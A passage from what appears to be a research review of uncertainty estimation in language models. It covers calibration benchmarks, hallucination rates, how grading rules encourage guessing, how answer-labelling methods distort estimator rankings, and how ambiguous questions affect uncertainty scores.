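| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

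Five models scored worse than the paper's baseline of 0.1875, which is the expected score of a system that picks options at random and gives each pick a confidence of 25%. A model can miss this baseline and still be far more useful than random guessing. For example, a model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% confidence would score 0.22. The random guesser scores better because it is usually wrong and always reports low confidence.

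The last column is a fairer comparison because it measures each model against its own constant-confidence score. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse than the paper's baseline but better than their own constant-confidence scores, so their stated confidence carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly matched theirs. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all of its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, and many of the high ones went with wrong answers. Of the two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on constant confidence by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.040, so more of Gemini's score came from getting more questions right.

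Two hundred questions are too few to rank the top models. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is plausible when their mean is 0.1, each score has a standard error of about 0.014, much larger than the 0.002 gap between the leading models and the volunteer. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6, but that measures only how its score varied over three runs on the same questions.

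The human result is even weaker evidence because it comes from one volunteer, whose score cannot show how well people in general judge their own answers. The volunteer also had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The reported scores are inconsistent too. They are 88% on mathematics, 92% on spatial questions, 56% on word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions, which average 66% over four equal categories, but the paper gives 70.5%.

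The questions meant to be unknowable may not be. The better models stated about 25% confidence on them, as the prompt instructs for a random guess, but were right far more than a quarter of the time, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this gap as underconfidence.

The paper is also unclear about how refusals affect the scores. According to its text, a refusal counts as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse difficult questions. Yet the sample sizes in its results table include only responses that were not refusals. If the scores leave refusals out, adding them back would move GPT-5 Nano, which refused 18.7% of the time, from 0.133 to about 0.143. The same five models would miss the baseline either way. Treating refusals as random answers is also questionable because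 most refusals on word-lookup questions were about copyright, and a model that declines to quote a novel may still know the word.

All 15 models now have successors. ffrench-Constant and colleagues plan a public leaderboard, but the newest models in their published results are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1.

### How often do current models guess?

AA-Omniscience has results for the models of late 2026. Its questions require short, exact facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the models have no search tools. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each response. For example, on a question about the heating value of a kind of coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

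The original benchmark had 6,000 questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which removed saturated and public questions and revised ambiguous ones. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate. With *i* for incorrect answers, *p* for partially correct ones and *a* for questions the model declined,

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Because the rate excludes correct answers, Astra's figure does not mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

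The table shows how different the two quantities can be. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except those for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which come from Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable's rate, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other figures.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
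|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |

Fable has the highest hallucination rate of the four and also the highest net score, because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left for it to get wrong. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest net score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable, so its accuracy should lie between 65% and 79%. It would then have answered between 12% and 21% of all questions incorrectly.

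The better model depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about three times the credit for a right one, Carbon scores higher than Fable, and above about four times, Argon scores higher than Carbon.

The rate can change a lot between versions and settings. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older question set. On the newer set, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is worse than GPT-6 Astra's 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%.

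A wrong answer could be a guess, as Artificial Analysis interprets it, or an error in which the model has high confidence. The benchmark doesn't record confidence, so its results can't distinguish the two. The published rates also don't show how many of the declined questions a model would have answered correctly. Argon might be declining mostly questions it would get wrong, or many that it would get right. Rerunning the same questions without letting models decline would help settle this.

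### Does grading reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

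Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1 - p)$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). AA-Omniscience's net score uses *k* = 1, so answering pays when the model is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, it pays above 75%.

One objection to penalizing wrong answers is that it rewards models for not answering. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a system that declined every question would have scored zero in 2025 and ranked fourth of 36. They reply that no model did this, and that the lowest attempt rate was 42%. The problem has also shrunk as scores have risen, because zero is now far below the top scores.

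Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is harder. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, and an instruction to answer only if "confident" doesn't specify whether that means 50% or 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions. ConfidenceBench avoids the need for a threshold by asking for a probability and applying a proper scoring rule, but its prompt doesn't explain how the probability will be scored. A proper scoring rule gives a model a reason to report its true confidence only if the model has been told the rule or trained on it.

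Sceptics can also point out that grading cannot help a model that cannot detect its own errors. When GPT-5 did not answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining, despite instructions that declining was better. This shows that changing the instructions at test time isn't enough, but it does not refute Kalai and colleagues, whose claim is about habits that models acquire in training. The drop from 92% to 51% in OpenAI's models shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing from one model to the next. The drop fits the incentive argument, but the reason for it is not public. Some evidence suggests that the type of training matters as well. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, AbstentionBench found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining.

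A badly designed penalty can create new incentives. In the firm's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has 5%. Out of every 100 questions, Fable gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and the other 9 are declined or partially correct. If it correctly answered one of the questions it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20). The index would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for the hallucination rate, so the extra right answer would slightly lower Fable's score. Dividing wrong answers by all questions would remove this effect.

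### Why has no standard formed?

One obstacle to a common benchmark is that most leading commercial models do not return token probabilities. A benchmark for every kind of estimator would have to exclude many of the strongest models, and one that includes those models can test only estimators that work from text alone.

Contamination is another problem, because models may train on published questions. The usual defence is to keep the questions private, as ConfidenceBench and AA-Omniscience v1.1 do, but then outsiders cannot check them for errors. Contamination may be a smaller risk for AA-Omniscience than it seems. In October 2026, the firm compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of only 0.2 points, with the public scores slightly lower.

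Benchmarks also use different prompts, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier research showing that prompt design substantially affects calibration. Their own prompt gives 25 as the value for a guess, and models often answered with exactly that value. The same models might well score differently without this hint.

Even with identical prompts and full access, researchers would disagree about what to measure. Sound tests of ranking, probabilities and declining to answer can order models differently. Newer benchmarks add more targets, such as separating ignorance from ambiguity (ProbabilityBench) and scoring long answers (MUCH). Artificial Analysis has added a second index, which includes questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline and a check that decisions stay consistent when the options are reworded or the question is negated.

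No standards body or major laboratory appears to have adopted a common protocol. AA-Omniscience comes closest in practice, because one company runs it the same way on models from all the leading developers. But that company also owns the benchmark, and in October 2026 it changed both the questions and their weight in its index.

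## Why do rankings of uncertainty methods disagree?

Studies that compare uncertainty estimators often rank them differently, even on the same questions and the same model. One reason is that AUROC and most other measures require labels for which answers are right, and for free text these labels are estimates. A program or another language model usually assigns them by comparing each answer with a reference answer. This labeling rule is called the correctness function, and its mistakes distort the estimators' scores. Other disagreements would remain even with perfect labels, because an estimator that works well on trivia can fail on summaries or on another model's answers.

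### How answers are marked

The oldest correctness functions count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *m* words, the answer *a* words and the reference *r* words, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L (F1)} = \frac{2m}{a + r}$$

The evaluator picks a threshold, such as 0.3, and counts every answer that scores above it as right. Suppose the reference is "Selma Lagerlöf". The answer "The first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature was the Swedish novelist Selma Lagerlöf" has 16 words, of which two match, so it scores 4/18, or 0.22, and counts as wrong. The wrong name "Selma Lindgren" scores 2/4, or 0.50, and counts as right.

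A variant called ROUGE-L recall uses *m*/*r* instead, so extra words don't lower the score. The long answer gets full marks, but so would an answer that named Lagerlöf along with ten other writers.

Embedding methods such as BERTScore turn both texts into vectors and measure how close the vectors are, so they also need a threshold for counting an answer as correct. A judge model is a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, and outputs whether the two answers mean the same thing.

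*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on uncertainty in generated text. Judge models were the most common way to assess whether an answer was correct, used in 39% of the papers, followed by word overlap in 28%. Only six papers used human labels. Of the 61 that used automatic labels, 14 checked them against human judgments.

### Random errors and shared errors

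Suppose a correctness function gives the wrong label with probability *p*, whatever the answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derived the effect:

$$AUROC_{\text{measured}} = AUROC\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

Labelling errors move the measured AUROC toward 0.5, because AUROC is the probability that an estimator correctly orders a random pair of answers, one labelled right and one labelled wrong. If both labels are true, the estimator orders the pair correctly at its real rate. If both are false, the correct order is reversed. If only one is false, the answers are either both right or both wrong, so each order is equally likely. If each label has a probability *p* = 0.1 of being false, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74.

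This formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give a more general one. With *u* for the share of "right" labels that are true and *v* for the share of "wrong" labels that are true, it simplifies to

$$AUROC_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (u + v - 1)(AUROC - 0.5)$$

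Random labeling errors distort an uncertainty method's score more when the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Nine right answers and nine wrong answers are then labeled "wrong", so half of those labels are false. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.65. Tests of strong models on easy questions therefore need more accurate labels than tests of weak models.

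Random labelling errors do not change the ranking of estimators if there are enough answers, because they shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion. Santilli and colleagues proved that labelling errors can change the ranking when they share a cause with the uncertainty scores.

The main example is answer length, which affects both confidence scores and correctness labels. Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are right. Suppose a test set has 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each group is right. An estimator that gives every short answer more confidence than every long one has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. If the correctness function marks 10 of the 25 right long answers as wrong, only 10% of the labels are false, but the measured AUROC rises to 0.60.

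Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty estimators using seven correctness functions, four question-answering datasets and four open models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral). Changing only the correctness function changed the order of the estimators. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity (which is based on length-normalised sequence probability) and trained classifiers changed substantially. Answer length, included as a baseline, ranked well when word overlap or embeddings were used to label correctness, but came last when judge models were used.

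To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had four people rate each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The functions that agreed best with the raters were a larger Qwen2.5 model with a judging prompt and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether one text supports another, followed by ROUGE-L recall. These three also ranked the estimators more consistently than the other functions. The study's prompt asked for complete sentences, though, which probably made the length problem worse than it would be with one-word answers.

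*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar distortion with Mistral 7B. On questions from Google searches, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, and rose from fourth to first among six estimators. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity barely changed (0.709 and 0.700), although some other estimators' AUROCs fell a lot. Showing the models five examples of the expected answer format narrowed most of the gaps between AUROCs under the two sets of labels, which fits the length explanation.

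### Choosing a convenient correctness function

This sensitivity lets researchers make an estimator look better, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each of 14 estimators ranked in the top three on question-answering tests. Perplexity's share was 0.125 when they averaged several judge models and 0.444 when they picked the correctness function and settings that favored it most. Thirteen of the 14 estimators gained in this way, including answer length, which rose from 0.312 to 0.562. The experiment shows what selective reporting could achieve, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

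Some of the distortion comes from software. A widely used implementation of BLEU, another word-overlap measure, returns zero if either text is shorter than four words, and its version of ROUGE-2 returns zero if either is shorter than two. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so a perfect answer can count as wrong.

### Judge models as graders

Ilia and Aziz tested how well automatic labels reproduce a ranking based on human labels. They collected human labels for the answers of four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B) to 300 factual questions, 100 of which were ambiguous. They then ranked seven uncertainty estimators using the human labels and using a range of correctness functions. They grouped these functions into good, medium and bad by how well they matched the human labels.

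For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence ranked first under human labels. Its average rank was 2.3 under good correctness functions and 4.4 under bad ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, the plain entropy of sampled answers ranked last under human labels, but its average rank under bad functions was 1.3.

Ilia and Aziz conclude that labelling errors hurt the most informative estimators most. This is partly arithmetic, since random errors with *p* = 0.1 lower an AUROC of 0.80 by 0.06 but one of 0.60 by only 0.02, and an estimator in first place can only move down. Each combination of model and question type also had only 100 questions, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.05. Chance therefore probably explains some of the changes in rank, though a jump as large as entropy's looks more like the result of a shared bias.

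Their other main finding is that a correctness function's agreement with people only roughly predicts how much it will distort the ranking, because random and shared errors affect the ranking differently. A function with a few errors that depend on length can distort the ranking more than one with many random errors. The best judge for measuring accuracy may therefore not be the best for comparing uncertainty estimators.

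Judge models can also share errors with the estimators they help to grade. If one model both supplies P(True) and marks the answers, the same gap in its knowledge could lead it to give a wrong answer high confidence and then mark it correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the estimator's score. They add that judges' grades and stated confidence may both depend on the same features of writing style.

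If one judge labels both the training and the test answers, a classifier can score higher by learning to predict that judge's mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) guards against this by labeling the training answers with Qwen2.5-32B and the test answers with Llama 3.1 70B, but this doesn't help with mistakes that both judges make.

### The same estimators on different tasks

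Some rankings differ because the tasks differ. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 estimators on four tasks, using three models from 2023 (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B). In RAGTruth, a model writes a summary or an answer from supplied material, and human annotators mark the passages that the material does not support. PreciseWikiQA has short factual questions, and LongWiki requires long factual answers. NonExistentRefusal has questions about invented things, and the right response is to reject the premise. A judge model labelled the answers on the last three tasks.

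The table gives AUROC for five of the estimators and for a simple count of tokens, averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
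| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic density, which measures how closely sampled answers resemble the main one, was the best of these scores on short questions but worse than chance on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal. The attention score, which uses the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, was much better on those two tasks but worse than chance on LongWiki. Claim-conditioned probability performed most consistently across tasks. Among likely alternatives to each token, it compares the probability of those that keep the meaning with the probability of those that contradict it.

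The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of estimator pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When the same model's rankings were compared across tasks, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rankings from different models on the same task agreed more, with an average tau of 0.71 for LongWiki, 0.66 for PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for NonExistentRefusal. In these tests, the rankings depended more on the task than on the model, though both had an effect.

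The choice of judge mattered much less. When the researchers replaced their Llama 3.1 70B judge with Qwen2.5-72B, the new rankings of estimators correlated with the old ones at 0.906 to 0.995. The correlations were this high even for Mistral's long answers, although the judges agreed on only 72% of those labels. But the two judges could share errors, and the study did not check Qwen's labels against human judgments.

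On RAGTruth, 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama 2 13B's answers contained an unsupported passage, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the uncertainty estimators. People labeled these answers, so a word-overlap function cannot have caused the link between length and error. Longer answers have more room for an unsupported passage, and a single one is enough to make an answer count as wrong.

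Among answers of similar length, the token count was close to useless, as expected. Sequence probability remained informative for Mistral but fell to around chance or below for both Llama models, so much of its apparent success on their answers came from length. The researchers could not repeat this check on LongWiki or NonExistentRefusal because most of the answers had reached the length limit.

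The definition of an error can also change the ranking. RAGTruth's annotators distinguished passages that contradict the supplied material from passages that add to it. When the target was whether an answer contained a given type of error, estimators that did well on one type usually did well on the other, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.93. For the same answers, uncertainty scores and annotations, the correlations were negative, between −0.12 and −0.56, when the target was the share of the text affected and the measure was the prediction-rejection ratio.

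The bottom of the ranking was more stable than the top. Density-based estimators fit a distribution to the model's activations on training examples, and treat an answer as uncertain if its activations lie far from that distribution. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and its relative version, were each among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 task-model combinations. The study suggests that false answers come from the same model as true ones, so they need not look unusual.

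That explanation does not fully fit RAGTruth, where Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, far below chance. Reversing the score would give 0.73, better than any other score in that column of the table. But the reversal would not help on short questions, and a user would need labelled answers to know when to apply it.

Newer models show the same dependence on the task. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, including Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL3.5-38B. The best estimator depended mainly on whether the task called for a multiple-choice letter, a sentence or several sentences, but also on the model. On one multiple-choice test, methods that compare the meanings of sampled answers brought clear gains only with the strongest models.

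### Which disagreements can better testing remove?

Better protocols can remove much of the disagreement that comes from bad labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately under several judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of an estimator's AUROC could reach 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

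Averaging over judges cannot remove errors they all share, such as those caused by faulty reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question was who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", with no year given. Another was what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its reference answer was "(Wild) at". Disagreement between judges can therefore help find bad questions, but it will not reveal a reference answer that is plausible but wrong. The human raters in Santilli and colleagues' study would also miss such an error, because their instructions were to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge.

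A sample of human labels allows a more direct correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to estimate how often a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and adjusts the overall evaluation score accordingly. The same idea would work for AUROC if the errors were random. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a known error rate of 10%, a measured 0.74 implies a true 0.80. A single error rate cannot describe errors that depend on length, so the correction would not work for them. An evaluator would also have to check whether the judge makes more mistakes on answers that a particular estimator rates with high or low confidence.

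Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests or text that must meet stated constraints. This removes the need for a judge but changes the task. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that estimators that did well on code did not always do well on questions, so even a reliable ranking on code doesn't establish the ranking for trivia or medical advice.

They also suggest summarising many experiments with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each combination of dataset and model counts as a game between two estimators, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning the next game. Elo can compare estimators tested on only partly overlapping sets of tasks, which is difficult with average ranks. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2, and the final rating depends on the mix of tasks.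 If half the games are trivia, estimators that suit trivia will be rated higher. Their separate ratings for questions, code and constrained text differ, and they conclude that no single method is best for everything.

Rankings of uncertainty methods can differ between tasks and models even when the testing is sound. A protocol can report these differences clearly, but a hospital that wants to flag unsupported statements in patient summaries still has to compare estimators on its own kind of summary, with the model it plans to use. A threshold chosen on other data may also fail, even if the ranking stays the same.

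*Position* (2026), which argues that uncertainty methods amount to clustering a model's outputs, points out a problem that none of these remedies solves. Correctness is only a stand-in for uncertainty. A lucky guess counts as a right answer, so an estimator that correctly gives it low confidence gets a worse score, even with perfect labels. This matters little to someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, but it matters more for claims about what a model knows and for questions with several right answers.

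None of the studies that tested rankings under different correctness functions used the strongest models of 2026. Outsiders could repeat only some of these tests on those models, because the leading providers give too little access to run most of the 46 estimators. Researchers could still compare stated confidence with sampling agreement, using several judges and a human-labelled sample. If the models answer nearly every question correctly, evaluators will need especially accurate labels, because even a few right answers marked wrong could outnumber the real errors.

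## Can uncertainty scores tell ignorance from ambiguity and from consistent error?

A well-informed model asked to name a Nordic capital may spread its answers evenly over Copenhagen, Helsinki, Oslo, Reykjavik and Stockholm. All five are correct, but its semantic entropy is then ln 5, or about 1.61, the highest possible value for five meanings. A model that always wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia would have an entropy of 0.

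Variation in a model's answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for error. Distinguishing ignorance, ambiguity and consistent error matters in practice because they need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer, while a model that gets an ambiguous question should ask what the user means. If a model gives the same false answer every time, only an outside check is likely to catch it.

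### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy does well on ordinary trivia and why it should fail elsewhere. With $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers to a question and $p$ for the model's distribution, they split the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$CE(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + KL(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

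The left side is the cross-entropy, which is the total uncertainty. The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part, the spread of the true answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the epistemic part, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero when they match.

If only one answer $y^*$ is right, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the divergence is $-\ln p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees that the right answer has a low probability. With five possible answers and an entropy of 1.5 nats, for example, no answer can have a probability above about 0.40. Low entropy guarantees less, because the model may have put most of the probability on a wrong answer. Suppose the average of $-\ln p(y^*)$ over all questions is 0.3, and on 60% of questions the model's top answer has a probability of at least 0.99. The top answer must then be right on at least 89% of those questions.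 The average limits how common confident errors can be, but it doesn't identify them.

Both guarantees disappear when a question can have several right answers. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over the five Nordic capitals. If the question is "Name a Nordic capital" and all five are equally good answers, the spread matches the true distribution, so the divergence is 0. If the question is which Nordic capital lies furthest north, only Reykjavik is right, and the same spread has a divergence of 1.61. Tomov and colleagues prove that any score computed from the model's answer distribution alone must be the same in two such cases. Ensembles have a similar problem, because five models that each always name a different capital disagree as much as possible, yet their average matches the true distribution for the first question.

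The proof covers only scores that ignore the question. A reader can see from the words "name a" that several answers are acceptable, so an estimator that also uses the question might be able to tell the two cases apart.

### Testing the scores on questions with several answers

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took questions from the MAQA and AmbigQA datasets and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each one to ask for a single answer. They then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the accepted answers. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, checked whether each passage stated the fact. They used each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its probability.

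For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which give probabilities of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. Dropping every question that had an answer with no passages left 468 questions in the new dataset MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*.

They tested seven estimators on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They measured concordance, the probability that an estimator assigns higher uncertainty to whichever of two questions has the larger divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance level. The table shows the results for the base version of Gemma.

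| Estimator | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Relevance-weighted probability (SAR) | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural classifier on activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
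| Disagreement between three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all six models, no estimator scored above 0.67 on either ambiguous dataset. Iterative prompting tests whether a model changes its reply when the prompt suggests a wrong answer. It was designed for questions with several answers, but did little better than the other estimators.

On MAQA*, the problem was worse for larger models. From Gemma 3 1B to Gemma 3 27B, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Small models often vary their answers because they haven't learned a correct one, while large models often do so because they have learned several. The study did not include frontier models, but this trend gives little reason to expect scale to solve the problem.

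### Is frequency in Wikipedia a sound reference?

The measured drop depends on the Wikipedia counts, though the proof does not. Tomov and colleagues offer some support for those counts. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and results, and the models matched the reference more closely on facts with more mentions. When the researchers allowed for error in the counts, the estimators did slightly worse.

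These checks show that the counts are stable, but not that a well-informed model ought to match them. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would do so even with unlimited data. Frequency in text can mislead, as the example of green bananas showed. One of the study's own examples is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and the number of Wikipedia passages about metformin is a poor guide to the share of patients who should take it.

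The reference also penalises good answers. Suppose a model always answers the fire question with "oxygen". The study assigns a probability of 0.01 to right answers that a model never gives, so the divergence is about 2.2. A model that gives the only right answer to a trivia question a probability of 11% has the same divergence, even though it is nearly always wrong and the first model never is. This matters most for instruction-tuned models, which gave answers with a single meaning to most of the ambiguous questions. MAQA* and AmbigQA* therefore test how well an estimator predicts the distance from Wikipedia's frequencies, which can be quite different from predicting errors.

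### Missing knowledge, variable answers and ambiguous questions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid this problem by counting any valid answer as right. They built 539 triplets of related questions, which GPT-5 wrote and human annotators checked. A triplet in this style might ask:

- which Nordic capital hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics, where only Helsinki is right;
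- for the name of any Nordic capital, where several answers are right;
- which Nordic capital hosted "those Games", where the right response is to ask which Games.

The researchers tested 20 estimators on the instruction-tuned versions of the same three models. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio for two of them, where 1 is ideal and 0 is chance. The last column mixes questions of the first and third types.

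| Model | Estimator | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.372 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Semantic entropy | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.432 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Stated confidence | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.391 |
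| Qwen2.5 14B | Stated confidence | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.556 |

On questions with several right answers, semantic entropy lost no performance for Llama, almost none for Qwen and a moderate amount for Gemma. These losses are far smaller than the collapse on MAQA*, even though both datasets come from MAQA. The two studies used different measures, but their different targets probably explain much of the gap. Semantic entropy can still help find wrong answers on questions where it is a poor measure of the distance from a reference distribution.

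Ambiguous questions weakened the uncertainty scores more. A model that picks one reading without saying so may repeat it in every sample, so its answers look certain. Stated confidence was less affected for Gemma and Qwen, perhaps because the model rereads the question before it gives a number. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, but this probably understates their ability to do so, because the prompt told them to provide only the answer.

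If ambiguity makes uncertainty scores less reliable, identifying ambiguous questions should improve error prediction. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a classifier to detect ambiguous questions and used its output to weight two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. For Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, this raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513.

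Ambiguity probably does not account for all of this gain, because the dataset's own human labels raised the ratio only to 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the classifier's graded probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no labels. The classifier may also pick up signs that a question is hard, since it has more inputs than semantic entropy. The gain shrank to 0.016 when all six of the study's uncertainty scores were combined. Ambiguity was also hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.7 on AmbigQA.

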